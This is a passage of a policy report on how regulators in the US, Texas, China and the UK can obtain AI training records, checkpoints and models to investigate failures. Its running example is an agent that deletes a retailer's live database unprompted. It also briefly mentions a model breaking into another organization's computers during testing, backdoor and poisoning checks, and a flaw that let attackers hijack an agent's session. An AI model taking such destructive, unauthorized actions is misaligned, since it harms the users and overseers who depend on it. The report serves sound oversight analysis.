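The FTC Act does not expressly authorize the FTC to order a company to delete a model. In its own administrative proceedings, the FTC can order a company to cease and desist from an unlawful practice, and courts have long allowed it to add terms reasonably related to the violation. It can also ask a federal court for an injunction under section 13(b). Some deletion orders also rest on the federal law protecting children's online privacy, which allows civil penalties.

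Almost all the companies in the table agreed to their orders in settlements, and Cambridge Analytica, which was in bankruptcy, did not contest its case. Courts have therefore rarely had to decide whether the FTC can make an unwilling company destroy a model. A developer with billions of dollars at stake would have strong reason to challenge such an order in court.

The Supreme Court narrowed the FTC's remedies in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender that lower courts had ordered to pay about $1.27 billion. The justices ruled unanimously that section 13(b), which authorizes injunctions, does not let the FTC obtain restitution or disgorgement. The FTC can still seek refunds and damages under section 19, but usually only after a violation of one of its rules or a completed administrative case. After an administrative case, it must also show that a reasonable person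 would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

Most of the FTC's model deletion orders came after *AMG*, which concerned money and did not affect the agency's administrative orders. The ruling may have made deletion more attractive, because the FTC could no longer easily make a company pay but could still take away an advantage. But the Court also described section 13(b) as aimed at future conduct, and the name "algorithmic disgorgement" helps defendants because it suggests a penalty for past gains. The FTC's best answer is that a company that keeps using a model built from unlawful data continues to benefit from the violation, and that deletion stops this. The argument is strong for a model built on stolen photographs but weaker for a dangerous model trained on lawful data, where a ban on release would prevent the same harm.

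### How deletion destroys evidence

Deleting a model can also destroy the evidence needed to find out why it failed. Rite Aid's images and models were the best evidence of why its system flagged innocent shoppers. An expert could have run the same faces through the system at different settings, or compared its results for clear and blurred images. Once Rite Aid had complied with the order to delete the images and models, nobody could run those tests on its copies.

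The conflict would be worse in the database case. If the FTC found that the developer had trained its agent on customers' server logs without permission, it might order the developer to destroy the logs and every model built from them. The developer might then lose evidence that would clear it, and the retailer's lawyers could no longer compare checkpoints, test the agent in a replica of the servers or look for the training examples that had taught it to delete live data.

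Deletion clauses in FTC orders often let a company keep personal data that a government agency requests or another law requires, and the FTC could copy material before an order takes effect. Neither form of preservation is automatic, and a private plaintiff may not learn of the case in time to request it. A better order would take the model out of service at once but place a sealed copy with an independent custodian, for use only in investigations and lawsuits. People whose data is in the copy might reasonably object because they wanted that data deleted, so the order would need to set a date for destroying the copy.

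### The change of policy since 2025

The Trump administration at first tried to reduce the FTC's pressure on AI companies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the agency to review investigations begun under President Biden to ensure they did not advance theories of liability that unduly burdened innovation. It also called for a review of existing orders.

The clearest result came in December 2025, when the FTC reopened and set aside its order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce product reviews. The FTC cited the Action Plan and concluded that its original complaint had not met the law's requirements. In that complaint, filed in 2024, it had accused Rytr of giving users the means to post fake reviews, and a settlement banned the company from selling any service for generating reviews. The order did not require Rytr to delete a model. Andrew Ferguson, who was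 the FTC's chair by December 2025, had voted against the case in 2024, objecting to treating a tool as illegal because someone might use it for fraud.

The CIDs of October 2026 fit Ferguson's position on Rytr reasonably well, although they look like a reversal. Rytr's users would have written the fake reviews, whereas the new investigation concerns how developers test, secure and market their own models. Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which announced earlier that month that companies must immediately report and fix incidents. Politics may also play a part. Anthropic warned investors that it expected to remain a target of disproportionate government scrutiny. Because the commissioners decide whom to investigate, an AI developer's risk of an FTC investigation can change quickly without any change in the law.

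### State attorneys general

State attorneys general have similar powers and can act regardless of the FTC's priorities. Most states have laws against unfair or deceptive business practices that let the attorney general demand documents before filing a lawsuit. In Texas, for example, the attorney general can issue a CID for material relevant to a possible violation. The recipient has up to 20 days to ask a court to modify it, and a company that defies the court's final order can be held in contempt. Destroying material to evade the demand is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $5,000 or up to a year in jail.

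Texas also has one of the few general state powers written specifically for AI. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, the attorney general can respond to a complaint by demanding a description of the type of data used to train a system, along with its performance measures, known limitations and safeguards. Most of these items are high-level descriptions, but a final clause covers other relevant documentation reasonably necessary for the investigation. The attorney general could try to use that clause to obtain checkpoints or scoring code.

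Texas has used its general consumer law against AI companies. In 2024 it settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarizing patients' records. The state had investigated the company's claims about how rarely the software made things up. In August 2025 it sent civil investigative demands to Meta and Character.AI over chatbots it suspected were falsely presented as mental health services. Neither case shows that the state obtained a model.

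On the day the FTC sent its demands in October 2026, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, Curi reported. A lawsuit allows discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, which can go further than a civil investigative demand. Under the rules that most American courts follow, a party can ask to inspect, copy, test or sample the other side's electronic material. The states could therefore ask for their experts to run OpenAI's models, although OpenAI could object to the burden and ask the judge to restrict access to its trade secrets.

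## China's supervisory access to training data and algorithms, 2021 to 2026

Chinese regulators can ask an AI company how it trained a model without suspecting a violation or getting a court order. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must explain their training data to inspectors on request, and many must also test the data and submit the results in a report. The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees internet censorship. It shares the work with the police, the industry ministry and other agencies, and its local offices receive companies' filings.

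### The duty to explain and assist

On December 31, 2021, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other agencies issued rules for recommendation algorithms, such as those that rank news feeds or assign orders to delivery riders. The rules took effect in March 2022 and also cover algorithms that generate content. Article 28 requires companies to preserve network records, cooperate with inspections and provide "the necessary technical, data, etc., support and assistance" (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). The article does not define that support.

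Rules on deep synthesis, which includes deepfakes, voice cloning and AI writing tools, followed in January 2023. *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), as translated in the AI policy database AGORA, requires companies to "lawfully cooperate and provide necessary technological, data, and other support and assistance". This duty also applies to "technical supporters", the companies that supply a service's technology. Chinese inspectors can therefore go directly to a model's supplier, which American bank supervisors would have trouble doing.

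The most specific duty is in Article 19 of the interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023. Providers must explain to inspectors the "source, scale, type, labeling rules, algorithm mechanism, etc. of their training data", according to the translation held by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. They must also give technical, data and other support. AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), has "models" where CYRILLA's has "scale". The Chinese word, *guimo*, means scale, so the list does not expressly include models.

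In the case of the deleted database, an inspector could use Article 19 to ask where the agent's clean-up tasks came from, how many there were and how the developer had labeled them. Article 19 less clearly covers the scoring code. An inspector could treat the code as part of the algorithm mechanism, or as a labeling rule, since labeling rules usually tell people or programs how to tag training examples and a scoring rule does a similar job in reinforcement learning.

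The interim measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. If a Chinese developer's unreleased model broke into another organization's computers during testing, as Anthropic's did, investigators probably could not rely on Article 19, although the police could still investigate a suspected crime. The measures also give the CAC no practical way to obtain records from a developer abroad, though under Article 20 it can have other agencies block a foreign service that breaks the rules.

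### Filing a chatbot

Companies comply with these rules mainly through filings. Under the interim measures, the provider of a generative AI service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm. Most public chatbots fit that description.

Under the 2022 rules, a Chinese company that has trained a chatbot must make an algorithm filing within 10 working days of starting the service. It submits its name, the service's form and field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. The regulator then has 30 working days to issue a filing number, or to refuse if the documents are incomplete.

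In February 2024, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards published TC260-003, a technical document explaining how to carry out the security assessment. The company may test its own model or hire an outside firm, according to AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024). It must mark each requirement as met, unmet or not applicable, attach evidence and submit the report with its filing. If it tests the model itself, its legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for the legal review must sign the report. The legal representative may sign in two of these roles.

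A national standard with the same pass marks, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Its drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry. The table lists the main tests.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
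| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The company also samples each source of data before and after collecting from it, and must reject the source if more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a Georgetown University research center's translation of the national standard, assessors also check where the data came from. They sample at least 1,000 items that the company collected itself and look for records such as timestamps and sources. For data the company bought, they examine at least a tenth of the transaction records for contracts and the seller's assurances about quality.

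The Hangzhou company submits its documents through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Since November 9, 2026, it has been able to make both its algorithm and generative AI filings in a single online system, which the CAC (2026) announced in *Notice on the Launch of the Filing System for New Internet Technologies*. A business that only connects its app to another company's filed model completes a simpler registration with the local office.

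By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and another 955 applications had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). These totals were up from 988 and 598 at the end of June (Yicai, 2026). They exclude the separate algorithm filings. Foreign companies also file. A July notice from Beijing's internet regulator (2026) listed Apple Intelligence among seven services running on phones.

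### What the tests can reveal about a failure

An item or answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The list begins with inciting people to subvert state power, then covers discrimination, commercial violations and harm to other people's rights. The last two entries, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance. The tests examine what a model writes, so an agent could pass all of them and still take harmful actions, such as deleting a live database.

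Sampling would probably miss the cause too. If one training example in 100,000 had taught the agent to delete live data, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 4 percent chance of containing one. Even if it did, the person checking it would see an ordinary server command and have no reason to reject it. The software check covers far more data, but it searches for the same 31 risks.

TC260-003 also told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to make malware or biological weapons. It set no test for any of these risks, and the passage does not appear in the requirements of the national standard.

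Some of the newer standard's checks would be more useful to an investigator. Companies must regularly check their models for backdoors and audit the code they use for development. Assessors then review the training records to see whether the company checked for backdoors and how it dealt with any it found. They also look for records of safety tuning and the measures and test results used to judge it. An investigator could use these records to date a change in the agent's behavior, provided the company had tested for that behavior.

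CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. The T in GB/T marks the standard as recommended, but a company that wants to complete its filing has good reason to follow it.

### Logs, backups and corrections

The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires network operators to store network logs for at least six months, compared with Anthropic's 30-day default in 2025. The deep synthesis rules add a duty to store logs of generated content. But a network log may show only that an agent connected to a server at a certain time, not what it did there or why. The interim measures forbid companies from unlawfully keeping inputs that could identify users, which gives a cautious company a reason to store less.

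The closest thing to a duty to retain training artifacts is the national standard's requirement to back up data, models and tools. This requirement is meant to keep the service running, and a company could meet it with a copy of the current model and no earlier checkpoints.

Correcting a model can destroy evidence, as can complying with an FTC deletion order. Under Article 14 of the interim measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. The article does not require the provider to save the version that failed. The national standard likewise recommends that a company that finds a backdoor use fine-tuning or "machine unlearning", which tries to remove something a model has learned.

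### Rules adopted in 2025 and 2026

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect in January 2026. A new article commits the government to supporting AI research and strengthening the monitoring of AI's risks, but it does not give inspectors a right to examine models. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.

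In March 2026, regulators issued measures on ethical review. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, organizations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and some projects that affect people's behavior, emotions or health also need review by outside experts. The committees' files could later show what a developer knew about a risk before release.

The measures on human-like AI services, in force since July 15, 2026, regulate in more detail how companies build and run their models. They cover chatbots that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated them in full as *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026). Providers must check their training data routinely, guard against data poisoning and assess the safety of any synthetic data they use for training.

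A provider must send the provincial CAC office a security assessment, which covers its handling of training data, when it launches such a service or reaches one million registered or 100,000 monthly users. Provincial offices review the assessments every year and can inspect the premises of a provider that has not done its assessment properly. If a safety incident occurs, regulators can summon the provider's legal representative or most senior manager and require changes.

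These are the clearest Chinese powers for responding to an AI failure. They would suit a case in which a companion chatbot encouraged a user to self-harm, but would not help the retailer, because the measures exclude work assistants that offer no continuing emotional interaction.

### Explaining data and handing over a model

None of these AI rules mentions model weights, checkpoints or reinforcement-learning environments. A company can satisfy the first part of Article 19 by describing its data, and inspectors who want more must rely on the duty to provide "necessary" support. Such support could reasonably mean running a test for inspectors on the company's own servers or letting them search a dataset. It could also mean handing over a copy of the weights, but the company could answer that a test on its premises would be enough. In an interview with *Legal Daily* (2026) about companion robots,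 the law professor Zhang Li described the power modestly, saying that regulators could require companies with large or risky products to explain where their training data came from, who had access to data and how they had handled security incidents.

The police and state security agencies have a stronger claim. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organizations to cooperate when these agencies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which is broad enough to include model weights. But a commercial dispute over a deleted database would not normally give them grounds to demand data.

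The fines for refusing an inspection are small for a large developer. Under the original Cybersecurity Law, a company that persistently refused or obstructed an inspection faced a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or about $7,000 to $70,000. The human-like AI measures cap their fines at 200,000 yuan, even where someone has been physically harmed. Suspension is a much greater threat. Regulators can order a company to stop offering a service, and app stores must check filings and can remove apps that lack them.

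The public can see little of what regulators learn. In a 2022 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du found that the first published algorithm filings contained short, general descriptions. The filing form also asked for details that were not published, such as the datasets used. Inspectors must also keep trade secrets confidential.

The best-documented use of these powers is the vetting of models for release. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that local CAC officials were testing models from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance with batches of questions, many of them politically sensitive, and reviewing training data. The CAC's announcements include the number of completed filings, but not the number of inspections or of investigations after an incident.

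As written, China's rules give regulators some of the broadest access to AI training anywhere. Regulators can ask about the training of any public generative AI service at any time, without the formal steps the FTC must follow. The EU's power to evaluate models provides more explicitly for access to the model itself, but it covers only general-purpose models.

The argument that the Chinese system is mainly content control rests on how regulators have used that access. They have written detailed tests for forbidden speech and almost none for dangerous actions, and companies prepare their records around those tests. An inspector investigating the deleted database could demand an explanation on the day of the complaint, but would probably receive a file showing that the training data contained very little subversion or pornography. To find out why the agent deleted the database, the inspector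 would have to use the open-ended duty of support to obtain the scoring code and earlier checkpoints.

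## Compulsory reporting of large training runs under the US Defense Production Act, 2023 to 2026

From October 2023 to January 2025, US policy was to make AI developers report routinely on their largest training runs. Congress had passed no law requiring this, so President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry to meet national defense needs. President Trump ended the policy, but the Act still contains the power Biden used.

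### What section 705 allows

The Act has three active parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides money to expand production of critical goods. Title VII contains general provisions, including the section 705 power to gather information.

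Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president can require reports, take sworn testimony and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". The demand must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conducts these studies through surveys, most of which collect information on employment, supply chains, finances and research.

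Parts of Section 705 would suit an investigator of an AI failure better than the FTC's powers do. The government does not have to suspect anyone of breaking the law. The term "property" could cover weights and reinforcement-learning environments without a dispute over whether they are documents. The section also lets the president require "the keeping of such records", which could be used to make developers retain checkpoints and logs.

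The section also requires officials to first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. A company can keep its original records on its premises if it supplies a copy certified under oath or agrees with the government on a statement of the information in them. If the government asked for weights, a developer would probably press for a statement.

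Willfully refusing a demand is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large developer, but executives would take the prison term seriously. If someone defies a subpoena, a federal court can order them to testify or produce documents, and punish them for contempt if they still refuse. The subpoena clause does not mention inspections, but section 706 lets the government ask a court to enforce any provision of the Act.

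Companies can ask the government to keep what they submit confidential. The government may then disclose it only if the president decides that secrecy would be against the interest of national defense. An official who willfully leaks it faces the same penalties as a company that refuses a demand.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly applicable models that have at least tens of billions of weights and could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

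Companies had to report their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, and the weights' physical and digital security. They had to give the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and describe what they had done in response. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

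The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

Developers can estimate the total before a run begins. When a model processes a token, which is a word or part of a word, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Training therefore needs about six operations per weight per token. For a model with 1 trillion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens, the sum is:

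6 × 10^12 weights × (2 × 10^13) tokens = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

This run would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a fifth more than the reporting threshold of 10^26. The order's threshold for reporting a cluster is a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, would complete the run in about 35 days. If the developer stopped at 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold for a run. The full run would also fall below it, at about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, if the model used only a tenth of its weights for each token, as many large models use only some of theirs.

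None of the reporting duties required a developer to hand over weights. A company could comply by stating that it owned the weights, stored them encrypted in two data centers and let 40 employees use them. This information bears on the risk of theft or misuse, but it would not help explain why a model had behaved badly. In the database case, the red-team results might include a test in which the agent deleted live data, but only if the developer had run one. The order did not require developers to submit scoring code or checkpoints, and a failure after release did not by itself trigger a report.

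### The first survey and the proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. BIS treated the answers as confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much the companies disclosed. This survey is the only known use of section 705 to make AI developers report on their training.

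In September 2024 BIS proposed to replace the single survey with quarterly reporting. Under the proposed rule, available on govinfo, a company would notify BIS by email of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to begin within six months. BIS would then send the company questions.

If the developer of the trillion-weight model planned to begin training in August 2025, it would have to notify BIS by April 15. If BIS sent questions on May 1, the developer would have until May 31 to answer them. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification, though it could ask for more time to clarify. After its last large run or cluster purchase, it would have to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report.

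The questions had to cover the three subjects in the executive order and a fourth, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models or to national security risks. BIS could also ask about other subjects. In explaining the rule, it wrote that the government needed to know how companies were training models to respond to different kinds of inputs. BIS could therefore have asked the developer of the database agent how its environments scored deletions, and the developer would have had to answer. But the rule gave BIS no routine way to check the answer against the code, and it did not require companies to keep checkpoints or environments.

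BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's work. The number of companies could be as low as zero because the model threshold was higher than the computing power used to train all or virtually all models then in use.

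The proposed rule's definition of training included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the rule did not specify whether a company should add the computation used in those stages to the computation used in pretraining. This would matter most for a company that trained another developer's finished model to administer servers. The additional training could fall far below the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations if counted alone, even if the model learned to delete live data during that training.

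Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to using computing thresholds at all. The advantage of such a threshold is that a company can calculate before training whether a run will cross it, whereas it can't calculate whether the model will have a dangerous ability. But better training methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold gradually exempts models it was meant to cover. The order required Commerce to keep the threshold up to date for this reason, but the proposed rule left it at 10^26.

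### Revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The proposed rule to carry out the order never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as unfinished in November 2024. It is unclear whether Commerce ever formally withdrew the rule, but a proposed rule is not legally binding.

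Trump's order on advanced AI, issued in June 2026, relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily with government testers. It does not license models or require approval before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### Whether a defense-production law can support oversight of AI

BIS defended its rule as a way to keep the defense industry supplied. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, signals equipment and cybersecurity software were already using AI models. BIS said the government therefore needed to know which models American companies were building, whether they were reliable enough for military products and whether attackers could disable or manipulate them. It also wanted test results on biological weapons, hacking and self-replication so the defense industry could prepare for enemies who used such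 models.

The Act's definition of "national defense" supports this argument. The term includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military production, and Congress has widened it several times.

Critics object to how broadly presidents have used the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, criticized Biden for basing AI testing and reporting requirements on a Cold War law meant to ensure the nation's defense. Grabow (2026) argues more generally in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidize industries they favor.

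The legal dispute is largely about what it means to "administer" the Act. Information about how many companies can train large models, and how well they guard them, could help a president decide whether to use Title I or Title III. A report on whether a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice has a much weaker connection to either title. The sentence that Congress added in 2003 could support both sides. The government can argue that because the power "includes" industry studies, it extends beyond them. A developer can reply that Congress would not have needed to mention studies if the power were already that broad.

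Permanent quarterly reporting is also harder to describe as a study than a single survey. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims power over questions of vast economic and political significance. A developer would argue that AI oversight is such a question. The government's best reply is that 5,000 hours of paperwork a year is a small burden, and that section 705 gives it no power to block a model's release. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on these arguments. A survey tied to military use of AI would probably survive a challenge, while a permanent system justified mainly by public safety would be much more likely to be struck down.

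### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The Act became prominent in AI policy again in February 2026, during a dispute over the military's use of Anthropic's model Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the Pentagon's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to agree. He warned that the government might otherwise use the Act to make it comply.

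A senior defense official said the idea was to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Such an order would have relied on the power over contracts in Title I, not the power over information in section 705. Its legality would depend on what the government demanded, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Making Anthropic serve the Pentagon before other customers would resemble past uses of the Act, such as the orders for ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Making it retrain Claude would be closer to ordering a product it did not sell, and Axios reported that Anthropic could make a similar argument in court.

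Some experts called the Pentagon's threatened use of the Defense Production Act against Anthropic unprecedented, the Associated Press reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that turning the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

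By the Friday deadline, the administration had apparently dropped the threat. It instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned its products across the government. A later Lawfare analysis argued that these steps also had serious legal problems.

The government issued no order under the Act, so the dispute set no precedent for using it against an AI developer. The dispute was also about what Claude could be used for, not records of how Anthropic had trained it. But it showed that an administration opposed to routine reporting was willing to threaten a developer with the same law. Developers now have more reason to fear that information they report for a safety study will later help the government pressure them, and more reason to contest a broad demand under section 705.

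### Whether a president could restart the demands

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950. The Act lapsed on September 30, 2025. In November Congress revived it until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The report's 2026 update records that in December Congress extended the date to September 30, 2026. The Senate's text for a stopgap spending law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date again, to December 11, 2026. Trump signed the spending law on September 2. As of December 5, 2026, the Act was due to expire in six days.

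Despite the senators' warning, the House Financial Services Committee approved a longer renewal by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. The bill would extend the Act to 2031 and raise the maximum fine for refusing a demand to $100,000. It would also forbid the president to use section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, which could exempt many chat logs and some training data from such demands. In June, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026) proposed attaching the measure to the annual defense bill.

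Section 705 gives the president its powers for two years after the Act lapses. The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* does not list section 705 among the provisions that remain in force after the rest expire, but a court would probably accept that the power survives, because the two-year clause would otherwise be pointless. A new survey would be harder to justify, since the president may use the power only to enforce or administer the Act, and there would be little left to administer once it had expired.

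While the Act remains in force, a president could restart the demands without new legislation. BIS already has rules for industrial surveys and authority to conduct them, delegated under a 2012 executive order. Its AI proposal was designed to use a survey program that the White House budget office had already approved. The program can also survey entities that are not traditional arms makers. In November 2026 BIS and the Pentagon announced a 3D printing survey of about 500 entities, which Newsroom America listed under the Act. Biden's example suggests that a one-time survey of AI developers could go out within three months. Quarterly reporting would take longer, because BIS would have to propose a new rule, consider comments and probably defend the rule in court.

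A new demand could also go further than Biden's. The president could require developers to keep their checkpoints and send inspectors to examine reinforcement-learning environments on the developers' premises. No president is known to have tried this with an AI company, and the government would need to show a connection to national defense. That would be fairly easy if the agent had deleted a missile manufacturer's production records. If it had deleted a retailer's customer database, the government would have to argue that the defense industry also used the same model or training method.

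## Voluntary access for government testers in the US and UK, 2023 to 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) regularly test leading AI models, often before release, but neither can force a developer to cooperate. Developers have let them work with versions of models that customers never see, which is more than the FTC is known to have obtained with its legal powers.

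### From Bletchley to standing agreements

The arrangements date from November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration about AI's risks, but it did not give anyone access to models. A smaller group of governments agreed with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that governments should help test new models before and after release. Britain and the US each announced an institute to do this testing.

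The companies were slow to follow through. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not given the British institute a model before release. In June, Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. In August 2024 the American institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release.

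In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Tillipman's *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing assessments for the time being, though testing continued.

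### What the testers received

In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They gave the models questions and tasks, some of which required tools, and published their results. They cautioned that their time and resources had been limited.

OpenAI allowed deeper access in 2025. It said that September that it had given UK AISI models with some safeguards removed, unreleased prototypes of new safeguards, and the written reasoning of the model that monitors for dangerous requests. Anthropic described a similar arrangement that let the institutes compare protected and unprotected models and see the scores its filters gave each request.

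| Model | Tester | Access | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Both institutes | Queries before release, including tasks with tools | A limited period of unpublished length |
| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Both institutes | Queries before release, including tasks with tools | A limited period of unpublished length |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | UK AISI | Models with some safeguards removed, and a safety monitor's reasoning | From May 2025, about two months before release |
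| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | Early access, then the released product | Unpublished |
| DeepSeek's models, 2025 | CAISI | Full weights, which DeepSeek publishes | No limit |

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is the closest parallel to the deleted database case. Its testers found two security flaws that together could let an attacker take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

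None of these accounts mentions a developer handing over the weights of a closed model, its training data or its reinforcement-learning environments. CAISI had DeepSeek's weights only because anyone can download them. Testers can use a model without safeguards to see what it can do when asked, which they need to know to judge whether it could help someone build a weapon. But the retailer needs to know why an agent did something nobody asked for.

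The testers' records could still help the retailer if it learned that they existed. For example, if a transcript from before release showed the agent deleting live data in a test, it would be hard for the developer to blame only the retailer's instruction.

### The order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, moved the most important decisions away from CAISI. It required agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

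The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners. If a developer planned to do that on October 1, the government could start testing on September 1. Press reports often describe this as a review before public release, but the public might get the model well after October 1.

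An unsigned draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The White House canceled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from technology leaders. Tillipman attributes the cancellation partly to fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing. The signed order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

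The order does not define "access", so the term could mean anything from queries to a copy of the weights. It does not mention training data, checkpoints or environments. Its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so an office agent that looks harmless but tends to delete databases might never qualify for review.

Outsiders cannot tell how the framework filled these gaps. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration showed a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others at a meeting on August 4 but did not plan to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

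### Whether release now needs approval

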